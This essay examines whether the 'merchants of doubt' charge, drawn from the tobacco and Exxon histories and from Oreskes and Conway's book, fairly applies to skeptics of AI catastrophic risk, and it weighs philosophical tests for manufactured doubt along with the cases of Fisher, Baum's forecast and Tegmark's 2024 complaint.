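# The "Merchants of Doubt" Charge Against Skeptics of AI Catastrophic Risk

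## How tobacco and fossil fuel companies paid for doubt

In a 2010 book of the same title, the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway gave the name "merchants of doubt" to scientists who helped industries dispute the evidence against their products. Some people who warn of AI catastrophic risk (the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) now make the same charge against skeptics who work for AI companies, own shares in them or take their money. Skeptics here are people who publicly doubt that such a catastrophe is likely or imminent, or that the risk is a sound basis for policy.

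The charge rests on a comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whose internal papers are now open to historians. Companies in both industries paid for manufactured doubt, which means producing or promoting public doubt about a risk to delay action rather than to find out the truth.

### Cigarettes

By the end of 1953, several kinds of research had linked cigarettes to cancer. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported, from interviews with hundreds of patients in London hospitals, that those with lung cancer had smoked far more than the comparison group. In December 1953 the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that when they painted tobacco tar on the backs of mice, 58 percent developed cancerous tumors. The Harvard historian Allan Brandt reviewed this evidence for a federal court in 2004, in the U.S. Department of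 Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*. He quoted Joseph Garland, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who wrote in September 1953 that Doll and Hill's latest figures showed an association "so strong as to be considered proof within the everyday meaning of the word."

The companies responded together. Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the big cigarette makers to the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Every major firm except Liggett came. They met on December 14, 1953, and the next day they met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*. In a memo written ten days later and reproduced in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm called the matter "a serious problem of public relations."

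John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health about ten years before. He thought advertising would not restore confidence, because everyone knows that advertisers serve their own interests, whereas science had a reputation for being disinterested. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes how Hill's staff considered personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety, but dismissed both as shortsighted. Instead, they looked for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had some other explanation for the disease. Such skeptics already existed, and some were eminent, including the statistician R. A. Fisher, so Hill only had to find them and publicize their views.

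Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations announced the new policy on January 4, 1954, in a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers." It ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to court papers from a 1995 Florida lawsuit quoted in *TIRC Announced*. The sponsors told smokers they believed their products were "not injurious to health," that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business, and that they would pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

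Many researchers had urged the companies to give their money to the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute or the National Research Council, arguing that the public would believe only an independent inquiry, but the companies kept control. The committee's executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training. Its first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, was the retired president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and a panel of industry lawyers monitored its work with lawsuits in mind. On the second day of the Plaza meetings, Hartnett had written that one of the roughest problems ahead would be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop." That concern seems inconsistent with a plan to follow the evidence wherever it led. As chairman, he told the public that there was no conclusive scientific proof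 of a link between smoking and cancer and promised that the committee would use every scientific means to get the facts.

Under questioning by the U.S. Department of Justice, Brandt said the committee attacked unfavorable studies in the press while paying for laboratory work on the basic mechanisms of cancer, which did not directly address whether cigarettes were killing people. By 1986 the committee, which had renamed itself the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, had more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers to its credit. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a comparison of tobacco and technology companies' funding of universities, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) accept that much of this research was good. Most of it, though, had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that assumed smoking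 was dangerous or nicotine was addictive, and they sought out work that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the defense also made use of the grants by showing jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's money.

The industry was paying for the appearance of an open question under diligent study. A researcher could help create that appearance by taking a grant and publishing honest work on cell biology, without falsifying any results.

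Inside the companies, the question looked much less open. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a research scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman reported that he had isolated several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, including a highly carcinogenic one, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. By 1959 he and his laboratory had identified about thirty such compounds, eight of which caused cancer in mouse skin. One of the potent ones had not yet appeared in anyone else's published work.

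The best-known statement of this strategy comes from a 1969 document in the files of Brown & Williamson. Its unidentified author wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way of "establishing a controversy." Most smokers will keep smoking as long as they think the experts are still arguing, so a tobacco company does not have to persuade anyone that cigarettes are safe.

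For decades, outsiders could not read the tobacco industry's internal documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies' presence at scientific events, credits whistleblowers and lawsuits with their release. The first research based on them appeared only in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. They agreed to close the Council for Tobacco Research and two sister organizations, and to pay $206 billion over 25 years, a figure given in Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026).

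The federal government sued the companies separately in 1999, under a racketeering law written with organized crime in mind. On August 17, 2006, the district judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006). She found that they had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers in most, though not all, of the areas that the government had alleged. They had falsely denied and minimized the harms of smoking for decades. An appeals court had already restricted the remedies she could order, and she imposed no heavy payment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Sebok (2006), in *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*, thought that the case had ended "with a whimper, not a bang." Kessler did require the companies to keep their litigation documents public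 for another 15 years, which matters a great deal to historians. In 2009 the appeals court upheld the manufacturers' liability and sent four points about the remedies back to her, according to *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009) in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws.

Kessler and the government's own historian, Brandt, disagreed about when medicine reached a consensus on smoking and lung cancer, and their disagreement bears directly on the comparison with AI. Brandt testified that the consensus formed during the 1950s. He could cite the American Cancer Society's study of more than 200,000 men, which found lung cancer deaths 24 times as common among smokers. In that decade the British Medical Research Council and the cancer societies of several countries also publicly called smoking an important hazard. But Brandt conceded at trial that "there was a group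 of skeptics," as the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* reported. Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but that there was no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

If she was right, the industry spent its first ten years of denial disputing strong evidence that scientists had not yet agreed on. Kessler still held that the companies' campaign of false denial began in the 1950s, because they acknowledged the link in internal documents while denying it in public. On her account, the denials were false because the companies did not believe what they told people, and that can be true before the experts agree.

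### Exxon's projections and the oil industry's public line

The fullest record of what fossil fuel companies privately knew about climate change comes from Exxon, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999. In 2015 journalists published internal memos in which company scientists, starting in 1977, had warned executives of potentially catastrophic warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined how accurate those scientists' forecasts had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for every projection that gave future temperatures together with the greenhouse gas levels behind them. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, typically with academic co-authors, and had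 taken the other four from outside researchers.

The simplest test compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that thermometers recorded, from the year of the document to 2019 or the end of the forecast. Ten of the 16 projections passed, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval of the difference between the two included zero.

A forecast can fail that test for an uninteresting reason, however. The forecaster may have understood the climate perfectly well and guessed wrong about how much coal and oil people would burn. The authors therefore ran a second test, on how much warming each model produced for a given push on the climate:

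iTCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in the extra heating that human activity causes, in watts per square meter, and F₂ₓ is the heating that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring, 3.7 watts per square meter. The result, the "implied transient climate response," is the warming per doubling. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this second test. Some of the 16 are high and low scenarios from the same graph, and when the authors counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. The study's much-quoted finding that 63 to 83 percent of Exxon's projections were accurate comes from the two tests, each counted both ways.

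| Measure | Exxon and ExxonMobil (16 projections, 1977–2003) | Academic and government models (18 projections, 1970–2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score, temperature over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill score, adjusted for emissions | 67% | 69% |

A skill score of 100 percent means perfect agreement with the observations, and zero means the model did no better than a guess of no change. The models Exxon built itself averaged 72 and 75 percent on the two measures. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which did much to make global warming a public issue, score between 38 and 66 percent on the first measure.

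Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know that the forecasts would prove accurate, so it is more telling to compare them with what other scientists believed at the time. The company's researchers expected about the same warming as other scientists, with a similar margin of error (21 percent for Exxon and 16 percent for the others), and they never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 also estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

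In public, Exxon cast doubt on climate projections like its own. A 1988 internal memo set out a policy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that projections of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation." His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, although a 1982 Exxon projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

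Exxon's knowledge was only partly private, because five of the twelve documents were publicly available scientific papers. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, kept some of Rodgman's research secret. What Exxon's executives told the public contradicted what its scientists wrote in memos and journals. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, as the paper discloses, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These interests are relevant to assessing their work, just as Exxon's are to assessing its statements. But the company documents are public, and other researchers can repeat the calculations.

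Exxon had allies in the Global Climate Coalition, which American oil, coal, car and utility interests formed in 1989. The coalition lobbied against mandatory emissions cuts until it disbanded in 2002. In a primer they drafted in 1995, its own technical advisers called the basic science of the greenhouse effect well established and rejected the leading contrarian theories. The coalition dropped the passage on those theories before circulating the primer, as Andrew Revkin reported in *The New York Times* in 2009.

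In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, drew up an "action plan" on climate science communications. The group would count the plan a success when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. It proposed to recruit and train five scientists without a long history in the public debate. The version journalists obtained was a draft, so it is excellent evidence of what the group wanted but much weaker evidence of what the industry went on to do.

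### What Oreskes and Conway argued

Oreskes came to the subject after publishing a 2004 paper showing that experts agreed almost unanimously on human-caused warming. She received hate mail, and people complained to her university. Conway, who was writing a history of atmospheric science, told her that the same people had attacked the scientists who worked on the ozone hole. When she looked into the names, she found links to the tobacco industry. She recalled the episode in *The True Cost Of Doubt* (2025), an interview for the Real Organic Project's farming podcast.

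*Merchants of Doubt* follows a small group of distinguished physical scientists: Frederick Seitz, a solid-state physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences; Robert Jastrow, an astronomer and popular author; the physicist William Nierenberg; and Fred Singer. In disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, members of the group sided with those who thought the evidence too weak to act on. Seitz and Singer had both worked for the tobacco industry, and in Oreskes's telling they later brought the same arguments to climate science. The subjects had little in common scientifically, and several lay far outside these men's expertise, but in each one the research pointed toward government regulation.

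Oreskes and Conway concluded from that pattern that the scientists were driven mainly by ideology rather than money, which people who use the book's title as an insult tend to forget. The scientists were Cold War anti-communists who sincerely believed that regulating the marketplace was a slippery slope to socialism. They wanted to hold off the state, so they allied with companies that wanted to protect their profits. "You cannot reduce everything to money," Oreskes said in the interview. Someone in the publisher's marketing department came up with the book's title, working from the 1969 memo.

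She accuses the scientists of bad faith because they said "I don't believe the science" instead of arguing against regulation. She accepts that people can oppose regulation and disagree about remedies in good faith.

This makes the thesis harder to answer and also harder to prove. A scientist cannot clear himself by showing that nobody paid him, because political conviction could also have been his motive. An accuser who drops money as the motive has to show in some other way that the scientific doubts were a cover for political ones. For the companies, internal documents provide that evidence. For the individual scientists, the Real Organic Project interview offers mostly a pattern of the same few people making the same moves in unrelated fields. That pattern is suggestive, but it would look much the same if a scientist's politics had made him sincerely too hard to convince.

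### Five features of the historical cases

The tobacco and fossil fuel histories give the phrase "merchants of doubt" a fairly definite meaning. Five things were true of both industries, and anyone who uses the phrase to make an accusation about AI has to show how many of them are true there.

1. Outside science had established a harm. Researchers with no stake in the product had measured it, in patients and mice or in the temperature record, though for cigarettes the campaign of denial may have begun some ten years before the full consensus.

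2. The companies privately knew of it. The proof is in dated documents by named employees. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that only litigation made the tobacco industry's intentions visible, and for that reason they decline to claim that technology companies are deliberately trying to influence universities.

3. The companies publicly denied it, in terms that contradicted what their own scientists had told them. Silence or ordinary optimism would be a different and lesser fault.

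4. They directed money at doubt, through research grants, public relations firms and trade associations. Much of the research was sound, so the quality of a funded paper does not settle what the funding was for.

5. They aimed at delay. The tobacco companies did not need to win the scientific argument, only to keep it going, and they found other ways to buy time as well. A strategy document prepared for a British tobacco company in 1989 shows that the industry knew voluntary marketing codes did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. It promoted them anyway, partly to keep binding rules away.

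## What separates manufactured doubt from honest skepticism

The tobacco companies' internal papers show what the companies intended. Accusations about AI often concern individuals, who leave no such archive and may well believe what they say. Whether such an accusation is fair depends on how manufactured doubt is defined. Writers have defined it, or something close to it, by people's motives, their conduct and the effects of what they say.

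Doubt is manufactured when people use it to delay policy. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* (Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner, 2017) similarly describes criticism used "for the purpose of impeding public policy making." On this definition, the doubt need not be false, and the scientist who first voiced it need not be dishonest. The skeptics whom John Hill's staff publicized for the cigarette makers may well have been sincere. To call one of them a merchant of doubt, an accuser has to show that the skeptic shared the aim of delay or knowingly served it.

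### Motive

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used motive to distinguish two kinds of skepticism about AI. He calls skepticism "intellectual" when people aim to understand the topic better, and "politicized" when they voice it in public for some other purpose. He accepts that people can have both motives for the same statement.

Politicized skepticism is a wider category than manufactured doubt because it includes ulterior purposes other than delay. For example, according to Baum's summary of his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), some AI researchers appear to profess skepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to protect their field's reputation and funding. They have reason to worry. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and the British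 Science Research Council slashed its support for the field after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. Another such "AI winter" followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who remember an AI winter may play down superintelligence for fear that new hype will end the same way. Their motive is partly self-interested, but they are not trying to hold off regulation, and they may be right about the hype.

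Motivated reasoning is different again. People who reason this way believe they are after the truth, but their wishes affect how they weigh evidence, so they accept welcome results quickly and hunt for flaws in unwelcome ones. An engineer who finds it easy to believe that his own work is safe may be as biased as any lobbyist, but he has no plan to delay anything, and a good enough argument might change his mind. Someone who raises doubts only to cause delay has no reason to change course when he loses the argument.

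Ordinary lobbying also falls outside the definition. A company that tells legislators a rule would cost too much, or would help its foreign rivals, is openly arguing about policy in its own interest. It manufactures doubt when it disputes the risk itself to delay the rule. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because "the evidence is too weak to justify this law" is partly a claim about the risk and partly a claim about the law.

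The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, explain why it is hard to identify manufactured doubt by its motive. They consider the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the 2007 report of the United Nations' climate panel. Most people sense that something is wrong with this offer, but the problem cannot be simply that the institute wanted a particular result, since scientists working within an established theory routinely expect particular results and try to get them. The institute's political or economic interests are not enough to explain the problem either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that a desire for fame or money can help science by spreading researchers across more lines of work than a pure love of truth would.

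Kitcher assumes that researchers also care about the truth. If they care only about the money or the politics, nothing stops them from bending their methods to get the result they want. Biddle and Leuschner think it plausible that dissent driven by such "depraved" motives damages science. They still look for another test, because some climate skeptics believe what they say, and because it is extremely difficult to show that a scientist acted solely or even mainly for reasons other than truth.

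### Conduct, effect and four conditions for harmful dissent

Outsiders can observe conduct more easily than motives. The usual warning signs of manufactured doubt are repeating refuted claims, hiding unfavorable data and hiding a sponsor. Concealment is stronger evidence than repetition, because honest inquirers seldom have much reason to conceal things, while some people repeat refuted claims out of sincere stubbornness.

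*Public Debate, Scientific Skepticism and Science Denial*, an article in *Skeptical Inquirer*, argues that denial takes similar forms whatever the topic and commonly involves another sign, talk of conspiracy. One writer, for example, accused tobacco researchers of being a "cartel." But an accusation of conspiracy doesn't always show bad faith, because some are true. Historians who say that the cigarette makers planned their response together are correct.

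Delayed action is not enough to show that doubt was manufactured, because honest dissent also causes delay. Sometimes it should, since holding up a law serves the public if the feared harm turns out to be imaginary.

Biddle and Leuschner combine elements of conduct and effect. In their account, dissent from a hypothesis damages the growth of knowledge if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
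2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids "producer risks," the costs to industry of accepting a false alarm, at the expense of "public risks," the harm to everyone else from dismissing a true one.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different parties.

The conditions depend on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists can never be completely certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner's example was that we should demand more evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

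Every study therefore strikes some balance between false alarms and missed harms, and a company's scientists might say that they have just struck a different one. Biddle and Leuschner answer with the case of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that is toxic because it resembles estrogen. Some industry-funded studies tested it on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, which made them much less likely to find harm. Toxicologists had an explicit standard that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested. Biddle and Leuschner argue that the studies were biased because they broke this standard.

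Such dissent can harm science as well as the public, though the harm to science is less obvious. Biddle and Leuschner compare it with a bad paper attacking Einstein's view that simultaneity is relative. Physicists would ignore that paper, because no powerful interest has a financial stake in the question. Climate scientists could not ignore Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, two critics from outside the field who attacked the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures by Michael Mann and his colleagues. By Biddle and Leuschner's account, the critics' 2003 paper used an incorrect version of the data, and their 2005 paper dismissed a real warming pattern as noise. Specialists soon rejected both papers. Even so, Senator James Inhofe used the earlier one to oppose a climate bill, and in 2005 Congressman Joe Barton sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history.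 Mann said that such demands took up a great deal of his time and forced him to get legal advice.

Attacks of this kind may also make scientists timid. The climate panel's reports have tended to underestimate carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise, and Biddle and Leuschner suspect that fear of being called alarmist is part of the reason, though they admit this needs more research. Scientists also generally guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed harms, which would produce the same pattern.

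None of the four conditions concerns motive, so McIntyre and McKitrick could have been entirely sincere and still have met all of them. The conditions therefore identify harmful dissent, which overlaps with manufactured doubt but is not the same.

### Objections to policing dissent

De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no proposed test reliably distinguishes harmful dissent from legitimate dissent.

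In his reply, *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objections to the four conditions. One is that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, are going against the interests of drug companies, so they cannot be protecting producers at the public's expense, yet they are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Miller points out that such examples do not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions. But the examples do make the conditions much less useful. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that outsiders can tell when a dissenter has violated a standard, because the two sides often disagree about whether a violation occurred. In the hockey stick dispute, for example, one group saw a signal where the other saw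 noise.

A test based on money does no better. In *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book, Furman repeats two of its examples. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the United Nations' climate panel, had investments in alternative energy. Excluding everyone with a financial stake would have silenced both men along with the tobacco consultants. In an earlier paper, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), Intemann and de Melo-Martín also rejected the proposals that acceptable dissenters must respond to criticism of their own views and share some standards with their opponents.

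Policing dissent can also hurt people who are telling the truth. Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but he thought some anti-smoking groups were making inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke and said so publicly. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, he writes that fellow advocates called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from a policy discussion list. This is only his side of the quarrel, but it shows how easily an accusation about funding can become a way to punish disagreement.

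De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather work on public trust. They argue that South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki turned to fringe scientists on AIDS because he suspected mainstream researchers of racism, and some 330,000 people died avoidable deaths. If he had trusted the mainstream, the dissenters would not have mattered. The argument is persuasive for Mbeki but less so for tobacco, because the companies exploited the public's trust in science.

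Miller tries to rescue the idea behind the four conditions. He calls dissent inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or sets its standard of evidence outside a workable range. His example of the evidence problem is an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybugs in 2001. After eight days, nearly all had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Anyone with both sets of records could establish that fault. Unfairness and illegitimacy are harder to establish because Miller treats them as ethical and political questions, and people who disagree about regulating an industry will tend to disagree about who has been unfair.

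Sometimes the two sides also disagree about which mistake would be dangerous. In such cases, Miller advises following the consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it, for example because people of very different backgrounds reached it by several methods. This advice helps little where no consensus exists, and Baum expected scholars to find agreement harder to reach on superintelligence than on climate change. Miller also concedes that going after bad dissent may not always be wise, even when people can identify it.

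### R. A. Fisher

Ronald Fisher, whose statistical methods researchers still use, is a hard case for all of these tests. In July 1957 he wrote to the *British Medical Journal* to protest its call for a publicity campaign on the dangers of smoking. He agreed that further investigation had been justified but denied that anyone had settled the matter. In a second letter he offered two other explanations for the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. The early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke, or the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease.

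Fisher did look for evidence. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), a pamphlet that reprints his letters, reports that among German male twins, smoking habits were distinctly different in 24 percent of identical pairs and 51 percent of fraternal ones. When a critic suggested that identical twins influence each other more, Fisher produced data from a London hospital on 27 identical pairs of women separated at or soon after birth, 23 of whom had similar habits. This was reasonable evidence that genes affect smoking, but it did not show that those genes also cause lung cancer. Stolley (1991) notes in *When Genius Errs* that Fisher never organized a study to find out.

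Fisher's cleverest argument was that if smoke in the lungs causes cancer, people who inhale should get it more often. He reworked the counts from Doll and Hill's London interviews and calculated that, if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men with cancer would have been inhalers, but only 399 were. He asked sarcastically why the researchers had not told the world that inhaling prevents cancer. A letter in The Spectator's *Lung cancer and smoking* replied that Doll and Hill's 1952 study, of 1,400 patients, seemed to show no effect either way. Even that was awkward for the simplest version of the smoking theory. But Fisher gave great weight to this one anomaly and dismissed other findings as mere restatements of the original association, including that heavy smokers had more cancer than light smokers and that people who quit had less.

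He was also working for the industry. On July 8, 1957, two days after his first letter appeared, a minister told Parliament that Fisher was "one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee" (Hansard, 1957). The connection was public, but the note about the author in the 1959 pamphlet doesn't mention it. The note lists his medals and professorships and calls the work "fair-minded."

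*How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive and did not set out to mislead anyone. Stolley thinks the consultancy may have influenced Fisher, but lists other possible causes: he smoked, disliked mass public health campaigns, thought medical research neglected genetics, and had strayed too far outside his own field. All of this fits motivated reasoning, but it does not show that he privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer or wanted to gain time for the companies. If manufactured doubt is defined by motive, the accusation fails for lack of evidence.

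Fisher published his numbers, and other people could test his hypotheses, but he ignored most of the evidence and called the campaign against smoking "terrifying propaganda." Whatever he intended, his doubts were useful to an industry that wanted delay. His case meets two of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, because the stakes were severe and the consequences of error fell on different people. The verdict depends on whether he also broke an established standard. He applied an ordinary significance test to real data. Stolley's complaint is that he would not consider the whole body of evidence, and critics and defenders could argue at length about whether that breaks a standard.

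### Paid, unpaid and borrowed skeptics

Three other kinds of skeptic raise similar problems. Industry may fund a sincere skeptic because it likes his views. An ideologue may spread doubt without taking any money. A lobby may promote the honest doubts of a scholar with no ties to it. The table gives a verdict on each person, but not on the companies that fund or promote them.

| Case | Motive: did he aim at delay? | Conduct: did he mislead? | Effect: did his doubts slow action? | The four conditions for harmful dissent |
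|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | No good evidence that he did | Partly | Probably helped to | Unclear, because the standard is in dispute |
| Sincere skeptic with industry funding | No | Not if he discloses the money | Possibly | Not met if the research is sound |
| Unpaid ideologue | Yes, if the scientific doubts are a cover | Yes, if they are a cover | Possibly | Can be met even if he is sincere |
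| Independent scholar whom a lobby promotes | No | No | Possibly | Not met if the research is sound |

Researchers argued for years about skeptics who took industry money. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, published in Science, drew on interviews with scores of researchers. Defenders of tobacco grants said that money without strings could support good, peer-reviewed work, especially by young scientists who struggled to get federal grants. Critics said that even researchers who kept their independence risked helping the industry claim that scientific doubts remained. Both sides could be right, since the defenders were talking about the researchers' work and the critics about what companies could gain from funding it.

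Accusing the researcher would require evidence that the money changed what he said, or that he understood its purpose and went along. Relevant evidence would include a contract that let the sponsor block publication, or results he had withheld. Having published the same opinion before he received any money would count in his favor. The case against the sponsor depends on how it chose whom to fund. The tobacco lawyers' choice of projects is therefore good evidence about the industry, but it is almost no evidence about the people who got the grants.

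An ideologue may manufacture doubt without being paid, so a search for payments would not expose him. Oreskes and Conway's physicists had similar ideological motives. He is guilty if he disputes the science to stop a law he dislikes while privately accepting the risk or not caring whether it is real. But his politics may instead have made him sincerely hard to convince, and an accuser would need letters, emails or colleagues' testimony to tell which. Demanding far stronger evidence for risks that call for regulation than for other scientific claims would be suggestive but not conclusive. A libertarian who says openly that he would oppose the law even if the danger were real has not manufactured doubt.

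Independent scholars are the easiest to accuse unfairly. The oil industry's 1998 draft plan to recruit scientists without a long history in the climate debate shows why a lobby would want them. A lobby can also use scholars without recruiting them, by promoting only the genuine results that suit its interest, a practice called selective sharing. A scholar becomes responsible when he learns of this and helps, for instance by letting the lobby present him as independent while it pays for his tour. Baum sensibly suggests that honest skeptics turn down speaking invitations if the hosts would use their remarks as a political tool, but a scholar who ignores this advice may simply want people to hear an opinion he believes is true.

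Judging this scholar by effect alone would mean blaming him for what strangers did with his work. The effect is also hard to prove. Inhofe's use of the hockey stick critique shows that a politician found it convenient. To show that the critique delayed anything, we would also need evidence that the climate bill would otherwise have passed, such as votes that changed because of it.

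## How the charge has been made against skeptics of AI risk

Seth Baum's 2018 paper on politicized skepticism was mainly a forecast that AI companies might one day cast doubt on the dangers of superintelligence to avoid regulation, as cigarette makers had done with the link between smoking and cancer. A survey had found projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, at Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber. Companies of that size could easily pay for a campaign as large as the tobacco industry's.

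Baum expected such a campaign to work unusually well. Many of the people best qualified to judge the risk also build the technology, which he compared to having agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Skepticism was already common among computer scientists who remembered earlier bouts of hype, so a company could easily find sincere allies. Nobody can run a test on a machine that does not exist yet comparable to the simple laboratory experiments that show how carbon dioxide traps heat. Some of the companies, especially Facebook, also had great influence over what the public read.

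Baum found few signs that a campaign had begun. The skeptics were not running advertisements, and much of the argument took place politely in academic journals. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher worried about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, he added an apology. Most of the skeptics Baum discussed had no apparent ties to industry. Even among the 45 projects in the survey, only two dismissed concerns about risk.

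Baum named a few people whose skepticism might be political. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had expressed doubts about superintelligence. One commentator suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as tame because his business depended on it, but Baum said this might be just conjecture. Some observers had likened the psychologist Steven Pinker to climate skeptics, and Baum saw a resemblance because Pinker was an eminent scholar speaking outside his field. Baum thought Pinker's arguments were flawed but knew of no documentation of his motives.

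These accusations are weak, and Baum did not claim they were strong. He accepted that the skeptics could be right. He also thought that companies might do the opposite and advertise their concern about superintelligence to look responsible.

### Tegmark's complaint about lobbying

By 2023, some people were using the comparison with tobacco as an accusation. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) described technology companies as "aping" the cigarette makers. Its evidence was a 2021 paper about the companies' influence on universities, which the physicist Max Tegmark had sent to the writer. The description fits Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison of tobacco and technology funding. If that was the paper, the article went further than its source, which made no claim about the companies' intentions.

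Tegmark made the accusation in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, had led a call in 2023 for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. *Big tech has distracted world from existential risk of AI* (Hern, 2024) reported his view that industry lobbying had shifted governments' attention from the risk of extinction to a much broader idea of safety. Only one of the summit's three high-level groups dealt directly with safety, and it covered risks ranging from privacy breaches and job losses to catastrophe. Tegmark said that a "huge push" by industry to distract people had held up the regulation of smoking for 25 years after the first articles on lung cancer. He felt the same thing was happening with AI.

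He dated the first articles to 1955 and regulation to 1980, but Doll and Hill published in 1950, and American cigarette packs had to carry a health warning from 1966. A more serious problem is that his complaint is closer to industrial distraction than to manufactured doubt. Industrial distraction means funding or promoting accurate research on one topic to draw attention from another.

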